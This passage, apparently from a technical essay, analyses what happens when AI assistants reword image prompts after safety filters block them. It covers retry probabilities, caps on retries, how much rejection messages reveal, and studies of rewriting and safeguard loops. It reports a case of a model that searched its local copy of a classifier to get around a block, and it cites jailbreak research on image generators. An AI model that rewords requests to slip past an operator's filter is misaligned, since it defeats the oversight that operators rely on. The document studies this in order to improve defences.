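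The purpose of a picture causes similar difficulties. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, so the same picture could be acceptable on a history worksheet and forbidden on a recruitment flyer. To cover such rules, v has to become v(p, c), where c is the circumstances of the request, including who is asking, who is depicted and what the picture is for. An assistant that tells the filter the user's real purpose helps it apply the policy correctly. If the assistant makes up a purpose, it gives the filter false information without changing the picture or the real circumstances.

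Sometimes the relevant fact is whether an event took place. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 include a category for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". OpenAI's picture of a politician in a hospital bed would be false only if the politician wasn't ill, and nobody could tell that from the picture alone.

Two identical pictures can also differ in whether the subject consented. A man might order an unflattering caricature of himself for his retirement party, and a colleague might order the same caricature to humiliate him. OpenAI says self-deprecating humor is hard to distinguish from bullying. It also expects some harassment to be recognizable only to the victim. An outside reviewer would judge such pictures harmless and set v near zero for every version of the prompt, so OpenAI relies partly on people to report the abuse.

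### Softened pictures that the user did not want

A generator that always returned a blank canvas would have a v of zero but be useless, so He and colleagues also measured how consistent the picture was with what the user wanted. For a famous cartoon mouse, they checked whether the result was at least a cartoon mouse. Rewriting raised the average consistency score slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the longer prompts contained more detail.

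This measure depends on users accepting the character's general traits. Some will, but the parent whose child asked for the famous mouse may regard any other mouse as a failure. The correction then follows the operator's policy but doesn't give the user the picture they wanted. To be honest with the user, the assistant should explain that it can't satisfy both the policy and the request.

Changing a picture that was already permissible is harder to justify. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI warns that rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning and shows that a small edit can be enough. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both his ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him. In another example, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a prompt about tiny potato kings, and both appeared among the potato citizens.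 Neither original prompt asked for anything objectionable. Users could not necessarily prevent such changes, since ChatGPT's instructions told it to replace the names of real people even if the user had asked it not to alter the prompt.

OpenAI later measured one type of unwanted change by using prompts that imply a particular appearance, such as a request for the founding fathers, and checking whether the people in the pictures matched. They did 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o image generation.

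To avoid needless changes, Jeon and colleagues had a model look at the picture before deciding whether to reword the prompt, with the option to answer "keep" if the picture was acceptable. They tested this on prompts chosen because they tend to produce offensive pictures with Stable Diffusion. Classifiers passed 51% of the original pictures, but the smaller of two models, when allowed one revision, chose "keep" only 7.9% of the time. It must therefore have reworded at least 43% of all the prompts even though their pictures had passed. Some of those changes may have been attempts to match the request better, but the larger model chose "keep" 36.8% of the time, which suggests that many were unnecessary.

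Allowing more revisions made the pictures safer but slightly less faithful to the original prompt. With the smaller model, the share of flagged pictures fell from 18% after one revision to 13% with up to three, and a score for how well the pictures matched the original prompt fell from 0.233 to 0.212.

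## What repeated attempts do to a filter

A filter that misses 5% of forbidden prompts lets through more than 5% of forbidden requests if the assistant can keep rewording them. Retries also let through permitted requests that the filter blocked by mistake. The first few retries mostly help these permitted requests, while later ones increasingly let through forbidden ones, so an operator needs some idea of how many retries to allow.

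### The chance that one of several attempts passes

Suppose every rewording is cosmetic, so the picture stays forbidden, and let p be the chance that the filter accepts any one wording. It rejects a wording with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it rejects n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a filter misses 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 22.6% after five attempts and 40.1% after ten. It passes 50% on the fourteenth attempt, or on the sixty-ninth if the miss rate is 1%.

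A check on the finished picture can give different results for the same prompt, because the generator draws a new picture each time. Suppose 90% of a prompt's pictures are forbidden (a v of 0.9), and the check catches 95% of forbidden pictures and wrongly withholds 2% of permitted ones. A single attempt delivers a forbidden picture 4.5% of the time, a permitted one 9.8% of the time, and otherwise nothing. If the application resubmits the prompt until a picture arrives, that picture is forbidden about 31% of the time. For a prompt with a v of 0.02, the figure is about 0.1%.

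### Why similar attempts gain less

The formula gives every forbidden request the same chance of passing, but real requests differ. Suppose a tenth of them have a 50% chance of passing on each attempt and the rest never pass. The filter still misses 5% of first attempts, but after five attempts only 9.7% of the requests have passed, and the total can never exceed 10%. Most of the extra attempts are for requests that can never pass.

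Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in records of language models' repeated attempts at 128 math problems and of repeated attacks on models with 159 harmful text prompts. On each problem or prompt, the success rate rose about as the formula predicts. The overall average usually rose much more slowly, because a minority of problems or prompts had such a small chance of success that they kept failing. The exception was Llama 3 8B, on which every harmful prompt eventually worked, so there was no such minority to slow the rise in its average.

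Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the idea into a forecast. They assumed that the chance of success varies from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have never succeeded is then roughly

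C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. With α at 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, doubling the number of attempts removes about 24% of the requests still blocked, whether that means going from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. If every request had the same 5% chance, going from 100 attempts to 200 would remove more than 99% of them. Using 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method.

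One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often within 15 attempts. An operator who compares two filters by sending each request once could therefore choose the one that is easier to bypass with retries.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much the formula can overestimate the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. The tests involved prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, not image requests. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 37.6% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If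 the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the formula would have predicted at least one success in about nine of them.

Rewordings by the same assistant are also likely to resemble one another. A developer in *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, had an AI model rewrite a blocked prompt to different degrees. The versions were much alike, described the same picture, and failed again. According to the error message, the block happened at the output stage, which would explain why rewording the prompt made no difference. This is one person's experience, though, and the developer believed the picture was harmless.

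### Why feedback makes later attempts better

An assistant that learns from each rejection doesn't have the same chance every time. If p₁ is the chance on the first attempt, p₂ the chance on the second, and so on, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the first attempt has a 5% chance of passing the filter and feedback raises that chance by five percentage points on each later attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 56.4%. Without feedback, it is 22.6%.

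Repeated attempts can reveal what triggers a filter, even when the only feedback is a yes or no. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that a classifier had blocked an early version of Claude Opus 5 from submitting a code change. The model ran the classifier locally and repeatedly split the input to find what had triggered the block, then worked around it. The block was a false positive, so the change may have been acceptable, but the same search would work on a correct block. Because the model had its own copy of the classifier, a limit on submissions wouldn't have slowed the search. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

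Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of feedback loop to attack image generators in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*.

### A thousand blocked requests

How much retries help honest users depends on how many of the blocks were mistakes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a filter has blocked 1,000 requests, 900 wrongly and 100 rightly, and an assistant rewords each one and tries again. Each round gets 60% of the permitted requests still blocked and 5% of the forbidden requests still blocked through the filter. The forbidden requests that get through still produce forbidden pictures.

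| Retry | Permitted requests freed | Forbidden requests freed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 5.0 | 108 to 1 |
| 2 | 216 | 4.8 | 45 to 1 |
| 3 | 86 | 4.5 | 19 to 1 |
| 4 | 35 | 4.3 | 8 to 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 4.1 | 3 to 1 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.6 to 1 |

With each retry, the benefit falls sharply while the harm hardly changes. The first retry frees 60% of the 900 permitted requests that were wrongly blocked, leaving only 360 for the second. Each retry also frees 5% of the forbidden requests still blocked, out of an initial 100. After four retries, the assistant has freed 877 permitted requests and about 19 forbidden ones.

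Repeated failure is also evidence that a request is forbidden. At the start, 10% of the blocked requests are forbidden. That share rises to 21% among requests still blocked after one retry, 39% after two, and 60% after three. An assistant can't tell from a single rejection whether a request was forbidden, but under these assumptions a request that has failed four times, counting the original attempt, probably was. It therefore makes sense for an assistant to respond differently to a fourth rejection than to the first, even if the error message is identical. Some developers built loops that instead keep rephrasing until something passes, regardless of how many attempts have failed.

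### Where to cap the retries

To choose a cap on retries, the operator has to decide how bad it is to produce a forbidden picture compared with wrongly blocking a permitted one. If it considers one forbidden picture as bad as ten wrongful blocks, a retry is worth allowing as long as it yields more than ten permitted pictures for each forbidden one. In the example, that means allowing three retries. An operator that considers a forbidden picture as bad as 50 wrongful blocks should allow one. For sexual pictures of real people, the figure might be 1,000 or more, and then even the first retry would do more harm than good.

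The ratio for any retry follows from four numbers. If A permitted and F forbidden requests are blocked, and each round frees a share a of the first group and f of the second, the ratio at retry k is

(A × a) / (F × f) × ((1 − a) / (1 − f))^(k − 1).

The first part is the ratio at the first retry, and the second part shows how fast it changes. In the example, each ratio is about 42% of the one before. Keeping the price at ten and changing one assumption at a time moves the cap a long way:

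| Assumption | Ratio at first retry | Retries worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 108 to 1 | 3 |
| 500 of the 1,000 blocks are correct | 12 to 1 | 1 |
| 900 of the 1,000 blocks are correct | 1.3 to 1 | 0 |
| Rewording frees 20% of forbidden requests | 27 to 1 | 2 |
| Rewording frees only 20% of permitted requests | 36 to 1 | 8 |

In the last row, a clumsier assistant gets more attempts because it frees permitted requests slowly, so many are still left to free in later rounds. But eight retries would also release about a third of the forbidden requests, so the operator would do better to fix the rewording or the filter. Retries also make users wait. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, complex prompts can take up to two minutes.

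Like the basic formula, the example has the weakness of treating all the requests in a group alike. Suppose 600 of the 900 permitted requests pass 90% of the time and the other 300 never pass. The first retry still frees 540, but the second frees 54 and the third about five. The ratio drops from 108 to 11 and then to about 1, so the cap falls from three to two. If the forbidden requests vary this way instead, the easy ones pass early and later retries do less harm than the table suggests.

 

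The right cap depends on who uses the product and which rule the filter is enforcing. An operator can estimate the four numbers by having reviewers examine a sample of blocked requests and the pictures that reworded requests produced.

### Counting attempts across an account

A cap on each request does little against a user who opens a new conversation and starts again, so operators can also count violations by account. Under the terms of use in Microsoft's *The New Bing*, Microsoft can suspend users for serious or repeated violations, and users can appeal. In March 2024, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that Copilot had begun warning users whose image prompts it blocked that more violations might lead to automatic suspension. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also increase an attacker's chance of being detected. This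 is one reason its test results, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, may overstate the danger in practice.

Counting blocks by account also punishes honest users, because mistaken blocks add up. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of permitted requests, independently of one another, a rule that suspends people after three blocks would suspend about a third of honest users who make 100 requests. In *Unreasonable Suspension of Copilot* (Gu, 2025), a user complained of losing access while getting help with a melody. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system applies an automatic one-hour lockout when a user violates the policy, but didn't establish what the violation was or whether there had been one.

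Automatic retries make this worse because an assistant that silently rewords a blocked request twice could give the user three violations for one picture, if the operator counts every rejected prompt as a violation. To avoid this, the operator would need to record whether the user or the assistant wrote each prompt and treat the three as a single request.

### What a rejection message reveals

Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a model refusal, the image model declines, usually with a sentence saying it can't generate unsafe images, and the service marks the answer STOP. In a filter block, a separate check blocks the prompt or the response, and the service returns a reason code. The code's position shows which of the two was blocked, so the assistant can tell whether it has to change the picture or perhaps only the words.

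Google can also supply a support code that stands for one of 13 categories, such as violence, hate or celebrity, often with separate numbers for prompts and pictures. In the field hospital example, a violence code for the prompt would have suggested that the blood was the problem, so the assistant could have made the bandage clean and left the stretchers and lamplight alone. The assistant would have learned very little from a code in the "other" category.

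Google's Imagen generators have settings that control how much a developer learns about blocked pictures, from almost nothing to detailed scores. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that a developer who asks for four pictures may get only two, with no mention of the others. With another setting, the response includes a reason for each missing picture. A third setting returns scores for categories such as violence and war, rounded to one decimal place. A developer can use scores to tell whether a new wording has moved closer to passing, which a verdict alone doesn't show. Google limits this by leaving out the scores of blocked pictures and of some sensitive filters, and Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists the scores as off by default. The scores can also mislead because Google doesn't filter on every category it scores, so a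 blocked prompt may have a high health score that has nothing to do with the block.

Some of Imagen's error messages recommend a retry. The sample message for a prompt rejected by a filter attributes the rejection to "sensitive words" and includes the advice "Try rephrasing the prompt." An assistant that rewords and resubmits the prompt is following the operator's advice. The message also encourages cosmetic changes, because it locates the problem in the words.

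OpenAI's guide tells developers not to retry these errors automatically without changing the prompt or input images, but it doesn't rule out automatic rewording. The error may show whether the input or the output was blocked and list broad categories such as harassment, but it doesn't include internal labels or scores. In the sample code, a request for a poster humiliating a coworker triggers a hint to remove abusive language and focus on neutral visual details. The program displays the hint and stops, so a person decides what to do next. If that person removes only the insults, the new prompt might still produce a humiliating poster.

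### Whether to explain more

One argument for fuller messages is that they help wrongly blocked users, who are often the majority of those blocked. Someone who knows which category of rule the request triggered can change one detail instead of guessing. A clear reason also makes an appeal possible and lets a well-behaved assistant recognize a real violation and stop.

The argument against naming the category that triggered a block is that the filter can't distinguish between users with different intentions. The category that helps a teacher find the mention of blood in a prompt also shows someone seeking gore which part to disguise. That person can use each rejection to improve the next attempt, so the formula for rising chances applies.

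In the 1,000-request example, the disagreement depends on how much a fuller message raises the share of forbidden requests freed in each round. With the vague message, three retries free 842 permitted requests and 14 forbidden ones. Suppose a fuller message raises the permitted share freed in each round from 60% to 80%, so that the best cap is two retries, which free 864 permitted requests. If it also doubles the forbidden share, from 5% to 10%, those retries free 19 forbidden requests. When one forbidden picture counts as much as ten permitted ones, the five extra forbidden pictures outweigh the 22 extra permitted ones. If the forbidden share rises only to 7%, the fuller message frees more permitted requests and fewer forbidden ones than the vague message. At the same ten-to-one weighting, the two messages do equally well when the forbidden share is about 8.6%.

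Keeping a classifier secret can also increase its errors, according to research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their behavior to get a better result from a classifier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considered cases such as credit scoring, where applicants try to work out a hidden rule. It defined the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error of a hidden classifier compared with a published one, when both are designed to withstand gaming, and gave a condition under which this difference is above zero and publishing is the better policy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examined people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers because they can't see the current one. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes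 by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weight of the older versions, so a γ of 0.9 gives a factor of ten.

These results undermine the assumption that hiding how a filter works always makes it more accurate. They don't establish whether secrecy helps image filters, because they depend on a classifier built to anticipate how people will respond. If an operator published the workings of an ordinary filter, people would game it, and the filter wouldn't be designed to account for that.

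As a compromise, OpenAI gives developers the details for logs and support but advises most apps to show users a generic message. That works when a person writes the next prompt. In an automatic retry, the assistant writes it, and a generic message to the user doesn't hide the details from the assistant if the application passes them on. An operator could instead tell the assistant to stop or to ask the user, without giving the reason for the block. The filter won't enforce this itself. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers text models, describes filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behavior. The limit on retries has to be in the application's code or in the assistant's instructions and training.

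## What measurements show about rewriting ahead of a filter

Operators can also reduce rejections, and therefore retries, by training the assistant to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones before a filter blocks them. OpenAI measured the effect of this rewriting for its April 2026 system card on ChatGPT Images 2.0. The share of forbidden pictures fell by more than two-thirds, but the share that would have got past the filters hardly changed.

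### The same prompts in two modes

Images 2.0 can generate an image immediately (instant mode) or reason first (thinking mode). OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce forbidden pictures across all the categories it tracks, and ran them in both modes. An automated grader classified 22.0% of the instant-mode pictures as forbidden, compared with 6.7% of the thinking-mode pictures. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training that turns harmful requests into safe ones, which it calls safe completions.

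OpenAI then measured how many of the forbidden pictures its filters would have caught. The prompt layer checks text, and the image layer checks pictures.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures the image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Forbidden pictures the prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
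| Forbidden pictures at least one layer caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Forbidden pictures both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Undetected forbidden pictures, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

If the filters had still caught 96.1% of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode, only about 0.26% of all pictures would have been forbidden and undetected. The actual share was more than three times as high.

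The undetected shares are based on only 27 and 58 pictures. If each picture is an independent trial, the true rate in thinking mode could be from about 40% lower than in instant mode to about 50% higher. Thinking mode may therefore have brought a modest gain at the end. But a 70% fall, like the one in forbidden pictures, is well outside that range, so chance doesn't explain the loss of recall.

Thinking mode made correct rejections much rarer. The filters would have blocked forbidden pictures in about 21% of cases in instant mode and 6% in thinking mode. A user whose request has an acceptable version is more likely to get a picture, and the assistant has fewer rejections to work around.

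### Which forbidden pictures disappeared

OpenAI's counts are detailed enough to work out which layers would have caught the forbidden pictures in each mode. These are the numbers for every 10,000 pictures generated:

| Layers that would have caught the picture | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,507 | 249 | −83% |
| Image layer only | 415 | 265 | −36% |
| Prompt layer only | 193 | 71 | −63% |
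| Neither | 87 | 84 | −4% |

Thinking mode eliminated most of the pictures that both layers would have caught and almost none of those that both would have missed.

This may have happened because thinking mode removes the easy cases. The model and the filters are probably both best at recognizing blatantly harmful requests. If someone openly asks for gore, thinking mode draws something milder, and the filters have one less easy picture to catch. If a request hides its meaning well, thinking mode draws what the user wanted and the filters miss it, as they would have in instant mode. If so, the rewriting does no harm but mostly duplicates the filters' work.

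Rewriting may instead make harmful requests look safer. The model drops the alarming words, but the generator still draws the forbidden picture (the second row of the earlier four-case table). The prompt layer then misses a request it would have caught in the user's own words.

The prompt layer's recall fell by 29 percentage points and the image layer's by only 10. Rewriting could have caused this gap by cleaning up the words more than the pictures. Removing the easy cases could also have caused it, because thinking mode starts from the text and may react to the same telltale wording as the prompt layer. Cleaner wording can't explain why the image layer did worse, since that layer checks the picture. The forbidden pictures that remained must have been harder to recognize, either because thinking mode had removed the blatant ones or because it had toned some down without making them acceptable.

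OpenAI gives a single figure for the prompt layer and doesn't say whether it covers checks on the user's message or on text the model had written. If the layer checked the user's message, the text was identical in both modes, so rewriting couldn't have disguised anything. If it checked the model's text, either explanation could be right.

The removal of easy cases probably explains most of the drop, because that explanation holds whether the prompt layer checked the user's wording or the model's. OpenAI could measure how often rewriting disguised a request by running the prompt layer on both wordings for each of the 464 forbidden pictures. Rewriting helped a request past the filter if the layer caught the user's wording but missed the model's.

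Some of the apparent misses may also be the grader's mistakes. If, for example, the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of permitted pictures as forbidden, that would add about 12 pictures to the 685 in instant mode and about 32 to the 464 in thinking mode, where there are more permitted pictures. The filters would correctly let most of these through, but OpenAI would count them as misses. Repeating each judgment ten times, as OpenAI did, doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

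### What the test did not measure

In the test, OpenAI generated the pictures first and then determined what each layer would have caught, so the model never received a rejection or retried a request. The results therefore cover rewriting done before filtering and don't show what the assistant does after a block.

The measurements suggest that retries would be more dangerous after thinking mode has rewritten a request. The filters missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures in that mode, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. If attempts were independent, five of them would get a forbidden picture through 49% of the time in thinking mode and 18% in instant mode, though real attempts are rarely independent.

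OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden pictures to measure recall accurately. Since 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112, some prompts must have contributed more pictures than others. The 6.7% is too high if those prompts were unusually difficult, and too low if they were easy. OpenAI doesn't report the first run separately. Rerunning a prompt also gives less information than trying a new one, so the thinking-mode figures are less certain than they would be if each picture came from a different prompt.

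OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safe-completion training. The two modes differ in more than their rewriting, because thinking mode can also search the web and reason about the composition. OpenAI also did not test thinking mode with safe completions turned off.

OpenAI did not report wrongful blocks either. It counts an outcome as safe if the picture broke no rules or the filters blocked it, so wrongful blocks don't lower the score, which was 99.1% for instant mode and 99.2% for thinking mode. OpenAI cautions that it wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

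### The same pattern in Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts as a baseline.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

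OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. Both new versions produced significantly more safe pictures than Images 2.0 and triggered significantly fewer blocks. They also showed fewer forbidden pictures, but that difference wasn't statistically significant overall or in any category. As with thinking mode, the evidence for improvement is stronger before the filters than after them. Flare produced more safe pictures than Sunburst but also showed more forbidden ones, although OpenAI did not test whether the two models differ significantly.

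Results varied widely by category. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 90.4% of the political prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones. OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, so protection against sexual pictures came almost entirely from blocking. The gap may arise because a model can draw a political scene without the deceptive part, while a request for nudity may have no safe version that resembles it. Many of the political prompts may also have failed to produce anything forbidden.

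Some categories are too small to support strong conclusions. For extremism, the share of forbidden pictures shown fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new versions. The percentages in that category are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the improvement was one picture.

Comparing scores between the two cards would be misleading because the September test was probably harder. OpenAI reported 0.84% and 0.87% for Images 2.0 in April (lower is better), but Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the September test, where Sunburst scored 1.09%. OpenAI also doesn't say which mode of Images 2.0 it used as the baseline.

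The cards count blocks differently too. In April, OpenAI graded every picture, including those that the filters would have stopped. In September, it put blocked prompts in a category called "Unsafe Generation Blocked", whose definition doesn't require that the prompt would have produced a forbidden picture. Sunburst's blocks make up about 95% of its blocks and forbidden pictures combined. This figure looks like recall, but some of the blocks counted may be wrongful.

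The monitor in Images 2.5 reasons about the intent behind a prompt, which could help against disguised requests if the text it receives still reveals that intent. OpenAI says the monitor checks everything sent to the image tool, but that could mean only the assistant's cleaned-up version of the request. The results don't separate the effect of reasoning about intent from the effects of the other changes.

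### Loops built as safeguards

Developers have also built loops that redraw an image or reword a prompt to enforce a policy. In an early example, DALL·E 3 resubmitted the same prompt and used the output classifier to steer the new picture. OpenAI built this steering into the diffusion process, in which the generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture.

The 0.7% rate of suggestive pictures was for the launch version as a whole. OpenAI gives no figure for that version without the steering, so it isn't clear how much the steering contributed.

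Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, built a system called VALOR that rewrites the words first and can then redraw the picture:

1. VALOR compares the prompt with a list of blocked words and a set of unsafe phrases. It also looks for combinations that are offensive only together, such as pole dancing in a parliament.
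2. It looks for prohibitions that an image generator is likely to ignore. A prompt saying that naked running is forbidden may produce a naked runner.
3. If it finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt, with instructions that depend on the type of problem.
4. The generator draws a picture, and a safety checker examines it.
5. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a request for a gentler artistic style and generates a second picture.

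Zhao and colleagues tested every combination of four language models and four image generators. Their prompts for sexual content came from a collection by Schramowski and colleagues. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and no protection, 67.9% of the pictures passed a safety checker. With VALOR and a DeepSeek model as the rewriter, 92.7% passed. Across all 16 combinations, the share ranged from 86.7% to 100%.

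VALOR also did well on prompts from four published methods for attacking image generators, with at least 99.3% of the pictures rated safe. Zhao and colleagues generated at least some of these prompts themselves, but don't say whether they tuned them against VALOR or an unprotected generator. An attacker who could repeatedly test prompts against VALOR itself might get more unsafe pictures.

VALOR relies on its detection steps to leave harmless prompts unchanged. In one test on the offensive combinations, it wrongly flagged 6.5% of the harmless prompts and missed 11.2% of the harmful ones. When Zhao and colleagues removed the detection steps and had the model rewrite every prompt, it missed no harmful prompts but changed all the harmless ones. Even the full system would have altered the history teacher's field hospital request, because "blood" is on its list of blocked words.

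VALOR's extra steps took 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt. The system was much less reliable when it used a small language model as the rewriter. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, it missed up to a third of the harmful prompts in the test of ambiguous intentions.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, checked and edited the finished picture instead of rewriting the prompt, to avoid spoiling harmless requests whose prompts only look unsafe. SafeEditor is a single model that can both interpret and edit pictures. It receives the prompt and the picture, writes an assessment of whether the picture breaks the rules, and makes a small edit if it does. It repeats these steps on the edited picture until it finds nothing left to change.

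Zhang and colleagues trained SafeEditor on examples that GPT-4o had helped create. GPT-4o examined each picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5, decided whether to accept it and, if necessary, wrote a revised prompt for the next one. Among the examples that began with unsafe prompts, 12,595 ended after one round and 1,788 took four.

SafeEditor, an editing method, raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3% to 94.4% on two sets of harmful prompts. PromptGuard, which modifies the prompt, reached 96.9%, but its pictures matched the users' requests much less closely. It scored 25.1 on a standard measure of the match between text and picture, compared with 32.6 for SafeEditor and 33.6 for the unprotected generator.

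SafeEditor also seemed to cause very few wrongful blocks. On a set that included 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, it wrongly rejected 0.13% of the safe pictures, while four ordinary filters rejected between 0.83% and 31.4%. But the comparison favors SafeEditor, because Zhang and colleagues counted a rejection only if the model still hadn't accepted the picture after three rounds of editing, while each filter judged a picture only once. If SafeEditor altered a harmless picture for no reason and then accepted the result, that didn't count as a wrongful block, even though the user lost the original picture.

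### Who judges the final picture

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system that did the rewriting. If the same model changes a picture and checks whether the change was enough, anything it fails to recognize gets through both steps.

DALL·E 3 used the same classifier to detect a suggestive picture and to steer the next one. OpenAI ran that classifier on every output, so it also checked the result. The steering could remove only what the classifier recognized, and the final classifier missed 14 of OpenAI's 64 hard test pictures. Steering pushes the generator toward a low score, which only estimates how suggestive a person would find the picture, so it could even favor suggestive pictures that the classifier misses. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened. It says its evaluations relied on output classifiers, so the 0.7% may reflect some of the same errors.

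VALOR has a more independent check, because a separate program examines the picture after the language model has rewritten the prompt. But in the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues published, if the redrawn picture also fails, VALOR records the failure and delivers the picture anyway. An operator could easily fix this by withholding that picture, which would enforce a limit of one redraw.

The VALOR results may have a similar problem with independence. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of safe pictures with the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. If the loop used that checker too, the test partly measured how well VALOR could pass its own check. Results from two other classifiers are better evidence. On the sexual prompts, VALOR removed 94.8% of the harmful content by one classifier's measure and 98.5% by the other's.

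SafeEditor is the least independent, since the same model edits the picture and decides when to stop. It also tries to change as little as possible, so it will tend to stop near the boundary of what it classes as acceptable, where a small error can let a forbidden picture through. GPT-4o supplied the judgments in the training data and also decided which pictures counted as safe in the main comparisons. If GPT-4o tends to miss some kind of violation, SafeEditor may have learned to miss it too, and the test wouldn't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues used a separate classifier to compare different versions of SafeEditor, which is a better test of whether the edits work.

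Separate checks can complement each other even when one company builds both. In the Images 2.0 test, OpenAI's prompt layer caught about 48% of the thinking-mode pictures that the image layer also caught and 46% of those that the image layer missed, so the two layers' results were almost unrelated. Although the prompt layer's recall had fallen below half, it still caught 49 of the 107 forbidden pictures that would otherwise have got through.

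### What a filter could check besides the latest prompt

A filter that receives only the latest prompt has to assess it without the user's original request. Suppose the assistant has removed the famous cartoon mouse's name from the parent's request but kept a close description. A filter that also receives the parent's message can compare the two texts and check whether the prompt still describes the mouse. The history teacher's original message would mention the worksheet, and with that context the filter might allow the blood in the first place.

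The original request can also mislead the filter. If the assistant has designed a genuinely different mouse, the name in the parent's message no longer describes the picture. A filter that blocked every rewrite of a forbidden request would also block the corrections that OpenAI trained thinking mode to make. It would be better to use the original request to decide what to look for in the new picture, then judge that picture.

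A record of earlier rejections helps a filter because a wording that passes on the fourth retry is more likely to be forbidden than one that passes on the first. In the example with 1,000 blocked requests, about 1% of the requests that pass on the first retry are forbidden, compared with 11% on the fourth. A filter that has a record of the number of attempts could require a lower risk score each time. It could also check whether the assistant changed the detail that caused the rejection or only the words around it. But one wrongful block would then make the next one more likely. An operator could limit this by having the filter disregard a rejection if a person or a more accurate model later overturns it.

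The finished picture shows whether a rewording worked, but an image checker is useful only for the violations it can recognize. Nearly 63% of the prompts in Zhao and colleagues' test of offensive combinations were unsafe. Even without VALOR, the Stable Diffusion checker passed at least 84.9% of the resulting pictures. Some of the pictures may have been harmless, but the checker looks mainly for nudity, so it is unlikely to flag a fully clothed person dancing at a memorial.

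Giving the image check the earlier text would make its task easier, since deciding whether a picture contains one particular cartoon mouse is simpler than deciding whether it breaks any rule. A picture must be generated before it can be checked, but generation is getting faster. OpenAI says the Flare version of Images 2.6 can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. An operator could check a quick draft before using more computation on the final version, although faster generation could also let an assistant that retries automatically make more attempts.

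## Does rewording make the assistant an evasion tool?

An assistant that keeps rewording a blocked prompt until it passes can look as if it is trying to get around the filter. The accusation can be set out in steps:

1. A rejection is the operator's decision that this request should not be fulfilled.
2. The assistant knows about the rejection.
3. Its new prompt seeks the same picture.
4. The new prompt passes because of its wording.

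Therefore the assistant evades the operator's check.

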